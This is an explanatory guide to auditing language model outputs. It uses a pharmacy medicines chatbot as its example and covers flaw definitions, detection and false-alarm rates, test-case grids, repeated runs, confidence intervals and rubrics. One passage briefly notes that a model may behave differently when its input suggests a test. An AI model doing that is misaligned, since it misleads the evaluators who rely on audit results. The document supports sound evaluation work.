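# How to audit language model outputs, and how novices and experts differ in detecting flaws

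## What an audit of language model outputs involves

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and an audit of its outputs is a planned examination of those replies. The auditors write down what counts as a bad answer before they see any. They then put a chosen set of questions to the model under stated conditions, judge every answer against the same criteria, and keep a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. The result is usually a rate, such as the number of answers per hundred that broke a criterion. That rate depends on both the model and the people who judged the answers, because they overlook some bad answers and object to some good ones.

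Researchers were auditing search engines and hiring software before chatbots appeared. Metaxa and colleagues define an algorithm audit as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" and drawing conclusions about how it works and what effects it has (quoted in Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*). An output audit is an audit in this narrow sense, though other writers also use the word for an inspection of how a company develops its software and controls its quality.

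### Casual checks, benchmarks and company audits

Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions and notices a wrong dose has found a real error, but doesn't know how often such errors occur. They asked whatever came to mind and probably kept no record of the questions. But casual use is good at revealing kinds of flaws that nobody had thought of, which an auditor can then count. Deng and colleagues point to many cases in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour that expert auditors had missed, sometimes because the experts lacked the cultural knowledge or lived experience to know where to look.

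A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that anyone can run on any model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance published in January 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. One reason is that a benchmark is not designed for a particular product and its users. Another is that a single accuracy score records little. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to the ChatGPT website and to the programming interface for the same model. On each route they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses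 in total. Accuracy on the two routes differed by only two or three percentage points, but repeated runs gave inconsistent answers for up to 21% of questions, and switching on web search lowered accuracy by up to eight points. The accuracy figure did not include refusals, so the team had to count them separately. Their study is itself an audit that uses benchmark questions, so an audit differs from a benchmark less in its questions than in what the investigators fix, vary and record.

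An audit of the company that makes a model covers much more than an audit of the model's outputs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to use confidential information to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The risks they consider include model theft and harm from systems that a company uses only internally, neither of which an auditor could find by reading a chatbot's answers.

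*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit. Governance audits examine the procedures, lines of accountability and quality management of the organisation that builds a model. Model audits examine properties such as robustness and truthfulness after the model's initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. Application audits examine a finished product's intended purpose and its effects on users. Each kind requires less access than the one before. Governance auditors need access to staff, documents and training data, and model auditors need to be able to manipulate the model itself, but application auditors typically need only to send inputs and read outputs.

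Most output audits therefore belong to the application layer. They overlap with the model layer when auditors test a model's truthfulness before it is built into a product, though Mökander and colleagues warn that a strong score on a general truthfulness benchmark does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised domain. An output audit can establish that a medicines chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug, but auditors must look to the other two layers to find out why it does so and whether the developer knew.

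### The steps, with an example

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, and its pharmacists decide to audit 200 of the answers. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of the information that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave patients about cancer drugs taken by mouth.

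The pharmacists start by stating their concern that a customer might act on a bad answer and come to harm. This excludes some flaws, such as clumsy phrasing that couldn't mislead anyone.

Next they turn the concern into a definition of a flaw, meaning a property of an answer that breaks a criterion fixed for the audit. They settle on false statements about a medicine, missing warnings that a customer needs in order to avoid serious harm, and citations of sources that do not exist. A good deal hangs on this step. Sametinger and colleagues measured accuracy and completeness separately, and Copilot averaged 93% on the first but only 60% on the second. An audit that counted only false statements would have made the chatbot look nearly sound. Averages can hide omissions too. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* reports median scores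 of 5 for both accuracy and safety, which its authors call high, alongside critical safety omissions in 9% of responses. (ChatGPT-3.5 is now an old model, and the figure is no guide to current ones.)

The next step is to assemble test cases, each of which is one prompt and the conditions under which the model receives it. The pharmacists take 200 questions from the chatbot's logs. Sametinger and colleagues instead built their test cases by pairing each of four standard patient questions with each of 20 drugs.

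The conditions for collecting answers matter. The pharmacists put each question to the live chatbot in a fresh conversation and save the whole answer with the date and the software version. They ask each question once, which is the simplest plan but not the safest, because answers vary so much between runs. Sametinger and colleagues asked each question three times. Gemini refused to answer on nine of 240 occasions, sometimes refusing a question that it answered on another try, so an audit plan also needs a rule for handling refusals.

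An auditor, the person who judges whether answers are flawed, then scores each answer using the rubric, the written set of criteria and scoring instructions. In the cancer-drug study, the scorers broke each answer into separate statements, matched these with statements in a university hospital's fact sheets, and marked each match true, partly true or false. Statements with no counterpart in the fact sheets received no accuracy mark, so a chatbot could invent something on a topic outside the sheets without lowering its accuracy score.

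The pharmacists use the scores to estimate a rate. Simply dividing the number of flagged answers by 200 usually gives the wrong rate, and explaining why takes some arithmetic.

Last, they report the result with enough detail to interpret it, because the details can change the finding. *AuditKIT* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluating models, describes a case in which changing how the software extracted final answers from the same responses changed the ranking of the models. A report also needs a date, because its findings can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. Sametinger and colleagues collected the chatbots' answers in June 2024 and published in June 2026, by which time both companies had replaced the models behind their chatbots.

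### Misses, false alarms and the reported rate

Suppose that 40 of the pharmacy chatbot's 200 answers are flawed and 160 are sound. The true share of flawed answers, here 20%, is the base rate. An auditor reviews all 200 without knowing which are flawed.

| | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags the answer | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Auditor passes the answer | 16 | 152 | 168 |
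| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The auditor caught 24 of the 40 flawed answers, a detection rate (called sensitivity in medicine) of 60%. The auditor also flagged 8 of the 160 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 5%, so specificity, the share of sound answers passed, is 95%. The audit report will give a flaw rate of 32 in 200, or 16%, although the true rate is 20%.

A more suspicious colleague audits the same answers, catching 36 of the flawed ones and wrongly flagging 24 of the sound ones. That is a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. The 60 flags give a reported flaw rate of 30%, almost double the first auditor's, although the answers have not changed.

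The relation behind both results is simple. Write *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the rate that the auditor reports. Then

*p* = *D* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*).

For the first auditor this is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.16. Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*p* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*),

which statisticians know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper of 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges, language models that score answers in place of people. It works equally well for human auditors. Put in the first auditor's figures and the result is 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%. The second auditor's give 0.15 / 0.75, which is 20% again.

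Someone has to estimate *D* and *F* on answers whose status is already known, for instance by planting errors, and the estimates may be off. If the pharmacists believed that their first auditor caught 80% of flaws when the real figure was 60%, the formula would give a base rate of about 15% and leave about ten flawed answers uncounted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how this can happen when people measure a scorer's error rates on a convenient set of items that is systematically easier than the material that matters.

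When flaws are rare, an audit can overstate how common they are. If only 4 of the 200 answers are flawed, the first auditor, with the same error rates as before, will catch two or three of them and wrongly flag about ten of the other 196. The reported rate will be about 6%, three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers will be fine. This auditor's misses and false alarms cancel out when about 11% of answers are flawed; the audit overstates the problem below that rate and understates it above. The same paper on policy violations finds that false alarms account for most of the error when violations are rare, which matters for any audit of a chatbot whose answers are mostly good.

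A scorer who flags nothing is even worse, because the formula then has no flags to use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines model judges that check automated agents handling transactions, and reports a detection rate of around 20% for the judge. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate reported by such a judge is uninformative about the true rate, and that only independent human data can put a bound on it.

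Real auditors do disagree as much as the invented ones. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors assessed the same 70 answers that ChatGPT 3.5 had given in 2023 to medication questions from hospital staff. A doctor with one year of professional experience found factual errors in 32 answers, one with four years in 23, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years in 39. The chatbot's error rate was therefore 46%, 33% or 56%, depending on the doctor. Their agreement on factual errors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.486, well below the 0.667 that the study required for even moderate reliability. The doctors may have disagreed partly because they defined errors differently, since their comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors.

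Krichevsky and colleagues attribute the differences in counts to expertise, because the specialist found the most errors. That is plausible, but the counts are not enough to establish it. The study had no reference labels (verdicts treated as correct) to score the doctors against, so the specialist's extra flags could be catches or false alarms. The least experienced doctor also flagged more answers than the one with four years of experience. With only one person at each level, the effects of knowledge can't be separated from those of temperament.

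### Three kinds of expertise

The three doctors differed in medical experience, and most people would rank them as auditors on that basis. A domain expert has training or professional experience in the subject of the answers, and a novice has none or is still acquiring it. Knowledge of the subject clearly matters, because some errors can't be detected from the wording alone. For example, ChatGPT described tazobactam, a drug given with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. These were among the worst errors in its answers. But the relevant subject depends on the auditor's concern. If the concern is that a chatbot talks down to a particular group of patients, a member of that group may know more about the subject than a pharmacologist does.

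Knowing how language models fail is separate from knowing the subject. Models produce invented sources and false statements in an authoritative tone, and their answers may change when a question is repeated. An auditor who has often seen these failures will look up a citation even when the claim beside it seems right. A pharmacist who has not seen them may assume that if the hard part of an answer is right, the reference is real, which would be a reasonable assumption about a colleague's work.

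Auditing also takes practice, and even a brilliant clinician can be bad at it. It requires dull skills, such as applying a criterion to the two-hundredth answer the same way as to the first, or distinguishing false statements from those the auditor would merely have worded differently.

People learn these abilities in different places, so someone can have one without the other. Pharmacists learn about drugs from training, patients and colleagues, and none of that need involve reading a chatbot's mistakes. An engineer who tests models all day may recognise an invented reference on sight but not know whether a dose is safe. Sametinger and colleagues had a medical student with training in pharmacology assess all of the more than 3,200 statements first, and then a clinical pharmacist and a physician reviewed the work. The student was the least experienced of the three in the subject but, by the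 end, very likely the most practised at applying the study's assessment scheme.

Published evaluations rarely let a reader tell these abilities apart. In *Audit Cards*, a proposal for a standard way to report an evaluation's context, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, such as relevant domain knowledge or accreditation. Only three described their background, which includes whether they had conducted evaluations before.

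## Choosing test cases and how many

The pharmacists worry that a customer might act on a bad answer and come to harm, but they can't count such harm directly. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, propose rewriting any such concern in a fixed form: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. In one of their examples, the developers of a conversational search engine want to measure the prevalence of stereotyping in its responses to typical users. Auditors have to decide how to fill each blank, and different choices can produce different flaw rates for the same chatbot.

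### Filling in the four blanks

The concept is whatever the auditors will count as a flaw. Suppose a customer asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the chatbot gives the right figure without mentioning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Pharmacists will disagree about whether that answer is dangerous or just brief, so "dangerous advice" is too loose. They decide instead that an answer lacks a necessary warning if it omits any reason the medicine's official leaflet gives to avoid the medicine, take less of it or get medical help. Under that wording, the paracetamol answer is flawed because leaflets warn against combining the drug with other products that contain it.

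Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, faced the same difficulty when auditing chatbots for deception, which can mean stating a falsehood, creating a misleading impression or misrepresenting what the system can do. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that keeping the definition separate from the scoring instructions lets people with different perspectives join the debate about what the word should mean. Even if a patients' group has little to offer on scoring software, it may have a lot to offer on which warnings a patient needs.

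The instance, the unit that an auditor judges, could be an answer alone, an answer with its question, or a whole conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that scorers may label an output differently when they can see its input. "Yes, one tablet twice a day is fine" could be sound advice for an adult but a serious error for a four-year-old. Seeing the whole conversation can change the label again, since a chatbot might leave out a warning at first and supply it when the customer asks a follow-up question. The pharmacists choose one question with its first answer, so their audit will miss problems that occur only in long conversations.

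They define the population as all the questions about medicines that customers typed into the chatbot between January and March, leaving out questions about opening hours. The 200 test cases matter only as a sample of this population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy on all the potential questions similar to those on the list. The two need different margins of error, but evaluators who report one percentage often don't say which they mean.

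The amount is the quantity that the audit estimates. The pharmacists choose the share of answers with at least one flaw, so an answer with five false statements counts the same as an answer with one. They could have chosen the average number of flaws per answer, or the flaw rate for the type of question the model answers worst. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, suggests using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

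The finished sentence is long but leaves much less to interpretation. For all medicines questions that customers asked from January to March, the pharmacists will estimate the share of first answers that, when read with the question, contain a false statement, omit a necessary warning or cite an invented source. They may still have to change it. If most of the first 20 logged questions are about whether a medicine is in stock, they will need a tighter definition of a medicines question. Chouldechova and colleagues expect such revisions, and they concede that their framework does not help decide what is worth measuring.

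### A grid of cases

Suppose 60% of the medicines questions in the logs are about how much to take, 25% describe a new symptom, 10% are about taking two medicines together, and 5% concern pregnancy, breastfeeding or a child. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten questions of the last type, where a mistake could be especially harmful. To examine such questions properly, the pharmacists write a separate set of 200 cases using a grid, in which each cell combines a type of request with a type of flaw.

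| Customer's request | False statement | Missing warning | Invented source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much to take | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| A new symptom | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| Two medicines together | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Pregnancy, breastfeeding or a child | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 90 | 40 | 200 |

The pharmacists can't choose the chatbot's answers, but they can write questions for each column that give it an opportunity to make that column's flaw. A customer on warfarin, a blood thinner, who asks about ibuprofen needs a warning about bleeding, and leaving it out would be a serious omission. A customer who asks which study supports the advice gives the chatbot an opportunity to invent one. The auditors still check every answer for all three flaws. Fogliato and colleagues built their deception audit the same way, with 24 cells and five cases in each.

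Fogliato and colleagues consider the same number of cases per cell a simple default when the budget allows and all comparisons between cells are of equal interest. Neither condition holds here. Dividing 200 cases equally among 12 cells would leave 16 or 17 in each, and if three of 17 answers were flawed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 41%. The pharmacists also care more about a missing pregnancy warning than about an invented reference for a headache remedy, so they assign more cases to the cells where a flaw would do more harm.

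Equal allotment also distorts the overall flaw rate if someone simply averages the results. Suppose the chatbot's flaw rate is 5% for questions about how much to take, 10% for symptoms, 30% for combinations and 40% for pregnancy and children. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is about 21%. That figure would be right only if customers asked the four types of question equally often, and they don't. Multiplying each rate by its share of the logged questions gives 3 + 2.5 + 3 + 2 = 10.5%, about half as much.

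Reweighting corrects the mix of request types but not the choice of questions within each type. If the pharmacists wrote their pregnancy questions to make the chatbot more likely to omit warnings, a 40% flaw rate on those questions doesn't apply to the pregnancy questions that customers ask. The grid can show where the chatbot is weak, but the pharmacists need the random sample from the logs to estimate how often customers receive a flawed answer.

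Some cells may also yield less usable data than planned. A chatbot that never cites anything can't invent a source, so a low count of invented sources wouldn't be evidence of honesty. Fogliato and colleagues exclude a conversation from the rate if it gave the system no opportunity to meet or break any criterion. They note that these exclusions can upset the balance between cells.

### Where the cases come from

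Logged questions are useful because they show what customers really typed, including misspellings, half-remembered drug names and missing details. Auditors can use a random sample of them to estimate how often the chatbot gives flawed answers in ordinary use. However, the sample is likely to miss rare dangers, and it covers only people who used the chatbot during those months. It would not include questions about drug interactions from customers who had stopped asking them because the answers were useless. Some logged questions make no sense without the earlier conversation, and many contain private health information that the pharmacists must remove before anyone else sees them.

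A pharmacist can write the questions that the logs lack. For example, they could ask about methotrexate, which patients with arthritis usually take once a week and which can kill them if they take it every day. Expert-written cases also tend to come with a correct answer, since the expert had a particular hazard in mind. An auditor can use them to report that "the chatbot gave the necessary warning in 27 of 30 known hazards", but not to estimate how often customers run into those hazards. Their wording can also be too clean, because an expert naturally writes "methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets" where a customer might write "my little yellow ones". And experts can only write about dangers that occur to them, whereas Deng and colleagues found that ordinary users caught harmful behaviour that experts had missed.

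A language model can also write the cases. Fogliato and colleagues give a model the description of each cell and have it produce concrete scenarios. This fills a large grid quickly and makes it easy to vary one thing at a time, such as the customer's age. But the scenarios reflect a model's idea of a customer, and fifty generated questions may be slight rewordings of one. The international network's guidance recommends diverse items so that quirks the items share don't distort the result. It also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The pharmacists should compare generated cases with a sample of real ones before relying on them, and even then shouldn't treat the flaw rate as the rate customers experience.

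Finally, auditors can choose cases that target weaknesses they already suspect. Security researchers call the adversarial form of this red-teaming. A single success proves that the chatbot can produce the flaw, which may be all a developer needs to start fixing it, and the same cases can later test the fix. But Chouldechova and colleagues warn that anyone who uses red-teaming cases to estimate the flaw's rate in typical use is likely to "vastly overestimate" it. In their search-engine example, the developers first use red-teaming to discover that the system can stereotype people, then sample typical queries to measure how often it does.

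Mixing test questions from different sources without labeling them can distort the flaw rate. If a pharmacist finds ten bad answers while trying out the chatbot and puts those ten questions into the random sample of 200, the flaw rate could rise by up to five percentage points even though the chatbot is no worse. In its guidance on testing what models can do, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators who adjust their prompts on some questions must report results on others, and it lists failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes. The pharmacists can follow the same rule by trying out their scoring instructions on questions they will not count.

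### Asking the same question again

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it allows. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary, for example because of how the provider's computers batch requests. One run therefore shows only one of the answers a customer might receive. If the chatbot gives a flawed answer to some question one time in five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while five runs will all miss it about 33% of the time.

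The amount of variation depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) examined 12,000 responses to a request for unusual uses of plastic bottles. Between 11% and 34% of the variance came from differences among a model's answers to the same prompt. That was enough to make some comparisons based on single answers unreliable, although results from one creative task may not apply to questions about drug doses.

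Repetition is less useful for estimating an overall flaw rate than one might expect. Suppose auditors ask *N* questions *R* times each and average the results. The variance of the estimated rate, which measures how far it would move if they repeated the exercise with new questions, is

(*Q* + *W*/*R*) / *N*,

where *Q* is the variance between questions in the chance of a flawed answer, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only *W*/*R*. More questions shrink everything.

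How much repetition helps therefore depends on the size of *W* relative to *Q*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a hypothetical test in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. There *W* is twice *Q*, so two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Real questions may be far less evenly spread. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14%. The figure might be higher for a chatbot run at a temperature above the study's 0.3, or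 for questions of more middling difficulty.

They also calculated that, on their data, repeating problems improves precision for a given budget only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as another run. New problems easily cost that much when experts write them and software marks the answers. In the pharmacists' audit, a person has to read every answer and a new question from the logs costs almost nothing, so asking more questions once each gives better precision. But the pharmacists would then learn nothing about how stable the answers are. A sensible compromise is to ask all 200 questions once and repeat 50 of them twice more, which fits Zhou and colleagues' advice to run a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

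Two tests in NIST's *New Report*, which announces work by Keller and colleagues, show why stability deserves separate attention. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, some questions were much harder than others, but each question tended to get the same result every time. On the logic problems, the results varied more from run to run. A developer can't tell from the average score whether to look for particular bad questions, as in the first case, or for general unreliability, as in the second.

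Auditors who repeat questions also need a rule for combining the runs. Suppose a question gets a flawed answer one time in five, and they ask it five times. If they use the mean, the question adds 0.2 on average to the count of flawed answers. A majority rule would count the question as flawed about 6% of the time, and a rule that counts any flawed run would do so about 67% of the time. The mean suits the pharmacists' chosen rate, and the "any" rule suits a search for dangerous answers.

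Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers steadier. Doing so can change the average score as well as the variation, and customers would still be using the chatbot at its normal setting.

### Errors that the model makes every time

Repeating a test exposes an error only if the model doesn't make it every time. If the chatbot always gives the same wrong maximum dose for a drug, five runs produce five matching answers, and the agreement may reassure the auditor.

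Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They asked nine models of various sizes from the Qwen and Llama families science and trivia questions from two public collections, SciQ and TriviaQA. Each model first answered at temperature zero. Whenever that answer was wrong, the team drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if an automated test found that all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise. This cutoff is a little arbitrary, since a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would still produce 15 matching samples almost half the time.

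Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly, so these made up a growing share of all mistakes. The models were all from 2024 and were tested on quiz questions, so the results may not apply to newer models or to uses such as medical advice. Still, the trend gives reason to doubt that repeated sampling will become a more reliable check as models improve.

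Tan and colleagues then tested several automatic error detectors on four models. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A method that looks for disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, largely because self-consistent errors, by definition, gave it no disagreement to find. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones, even when its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions.

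A second model may help catch errors that the first makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier that used a second model's internal activity improved detection on all four models tested. Pharmacists can't access a commercial chatbot's internal activity, but they could put the same questions to another company's model and check the answers that differ more closely. This takes little extra work, but it will miss mistakes that both models make, and the 9.6% comes from a single pair of models.

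The dependable remedy is a source outside any model, such as the medicine's leaflet or the hospital fact sheets that Sametinger and colleagues used. An auditor may still miss the discrepancy, and planted errors, which are flaws inserted on purpose, can test whether they notice it.

### How many answers

The first auditor in the earlier example flagged 32 of 200 answers, or 16%. Another random sample of 200 would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a rate *p* from *n* independent answers, the Wilson interval runs from the lower to the upper value of

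[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. For 16% of 200 answers it runs from 11.6% to 21.7%. With the same rate in only 50 answers it would run from about 8% to 29%, and with 800 from about 14% to 19%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many answers.

Many evaluators use a simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which Miller recommends in a more general form. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that it fails on small samples. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Worse, if an audit finds no flaws, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the chatbot's true flaw rate is exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula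 works with thousands of questions, but the Wilson interval does just as well there, so an auditor can use it for samples of any size.

The difference also matters for measuring auditors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an 88% detection rate measured on 30 cases. The textbook interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 95%. Both intervals are wide, so 30 known flaws are not many for judging an auditor's skill.

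This interval describes the rate of flags, which differs from the rate of flaws. If the first auditor's detection and false-alarm rates are exactly 60% and 5%, applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to both ends of the interval gives a true flaw rate between about 12% and 30%. The corrected interval is nearly twice as wide, and uncertainty about the auditor's error rates would widen it further.

When auditors find no flaws in *n* independent answers, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the true flaw rate at about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *b*, the chance of drawing *n* sound answers in a row is (1 − *b*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *b* close to 3/*n*. For 200 answers the limit is 1.5%. (The Wilson formula gives 1.9%, because it allows for error in both directions.) A chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month could therefore give 150 flawed answers a month and still have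 a one-in-twenty chance of showing no flaws in a 200-answer audit. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the pharmacists would need about 3,000 answers, all without flaws.

Drug-safety researchers have long used the rule of three for side effects that a trial did not find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and the same question applies to an audit. If an auditor finds no flaws in 200 answers, the rule puts an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of flaws the auditor can detect. If the auditor catches only 60% of flaws, the limit for all flaws rises to 1.5% / 0.6, or 2.5%. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a particular age or sex. If a random sample included 60 questions about children and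 the auditor found no flaws in those answers, the limit for that group would be 5%, before any allowance for missed flaws.

To find out whether an update has improved the chatbot, the pharmacists need even more answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many cases are needed for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the flaw rate from 16% to 8%, each version would need to answer about 260 questions. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces this number. By Miller's formula, comparing the versions question by question halves the variance of the estimated difference if their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5.

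### When answers share a prompt

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the pharmacists had reached 200 answers by asking 40 questions five times each. If the chatbot gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so the second run adds less information than a new question would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*,

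where *ρ* measures how strongly runs of the same question resemble one another, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Zhou and colleagues found a median *ρ* of 0.744 in their programming tests. With five runs the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, which makes the 200 answers worth about 50 independent ones. The interval around a 16% flag rate then runs from 8% to 29% instead of 12% to 22%. If the auditors found no flaws, the upper limit would be about 6% instead of 1.5%.

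Other studies have found similar effects and some larger ones. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played games and many trials shared a prompt and a history of play. Allowing for this made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide. Different questions can be related too. Miller found that allowing for questions that shared a passage roughly tripled the margin of error on one reading test but increased it by only 10% on another. Sametinger and colleagues' 240 answers from each chatbot covered only 20 drugs, so poor information about one drug may make all 12 of a chatbot's answers about it worse.

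The correction depends on which population the auditors have in mind. If they care only about those 40 questions, perhaps because those are the ones on the chatbot's help page, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues found that, in that case, treating all runs as independent makes the interval about twice as wide as it should be. The pharmacists want to know about everything customers asked from January to March, so they need the wider interval.

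## Writing a rubric for scoring answers

The pharmacists have agreed to look for false statements, missing warnings and invented sources, but two of them could still score the same answer differently. One might accept a vague hint as a warning, and the other might excuse a wrong dose because it is too low to hurt anyone. They need to settle such questions in writing before they score the 200 answers.

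### The parts of a rubric

A *criterion* is the property that an auditor looks for. The criterion for missing warnings is that an answer omits at least one of the leaflet's reasons for caution. An ibuprofen leaflet gives dozens, so almost any answer of normal length would count as flawed if the auditor applied this criterion literally. The auditor therefore adds a *condition* that limits when the criterion applies. Here, a warning is necessary only if it concerns everyone who takes the medicine or something the customer mentioned. An answer about ibuprofen can now leave out asthma unless the customer brings it up. The paracetamol answer that ignored cold remedies is still flawed, because anyone taking paracetamol might also take a cold remedy.

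The pharmacists also decide what evidence an auditor needs before marking a flaw. To mark a warning as missing, the auditor copies out the leaflet sentence that requires it. To mark a statement as false, the auditor copies out the wrong words and the passage that contradicts them. Invented sources are harder to confirm because failing to find an article doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. For these, the pharmacists require a search of a library database and the publisher's website. Stricter or looser rules would change the reported flaw rate.

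The *scale* is the set of marks an auditor can give, here "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Rubrics in education more often have several levels of quality, each with a description. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people write such rubrics and use them to revise a draft.

*Severity* is the harm that could follow if the customer acted on the answer. Auditors can easily confuse it with certainty, and may be tempted to call a serious error moderate because they are only half sure of it. A *weight* is the number of points a criterion contributes to a total. Advice to take ten times the correct dose and advice to take slightly too much break the same criterion, so they carry the same weight, but the first is much more severe. A *combining rule* turns the separate marks into a verdict on the whole answer.

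### Four ways to record a judgment

Suppose a customer who takes warfarin asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen they can have for back pain. The chatbot replies that adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. It tells the customer not to add another anti-inflammatory painkiller, to get urgent help if they vomit blood or their stools turn black, and to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days. This is sound general advice, but the answer doesn't mention warfarin, and taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

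An auditor giving a single overall score might give this answer four out of five. Early evaluations of language models relied largely on such overall judgments, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). They are quick and can account for faults that nobody thought to list, such as a condescending tone. But a perfectly safe answer in stiff prose might also get four, and readers couldn't tell the two apart from their scores.

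An auditor who scores accuracy and completeness separately might give the answer five for accuracy and three for completeness. The three shows that something is missing but not how serious the omission is, because an answer that only left out the advice to take the tablets with food could get the same score. An auditor who likes how an answer reads may also mark it generously on every criterion.

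Yes-or-no items followed by a severity rating force the auditor to make a decision. For example, the auditor might answer yes to "Is a necessary warning missing?" and then rate the potential harm as serious. This format records partial success less well. If the chatbot had written "check with a pharmacist if you take other medicines", the auditor would have to count that as either a warning or no warning. The auditor may also fail to record a flaw that isn't on the list.

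Auditors can instead highlight the faulty words in the text and label each error. This shows a developer what went wrong and lets another auditor check the judgment quickly. However, the warfarin answer has no faulty words to highlight. Auditors can't highlight an omission, and several sentences that are each true can together give a false impression. Counts of highlighted errors also depend on whether auditors mark a whole sentence or only the wrong number in it.

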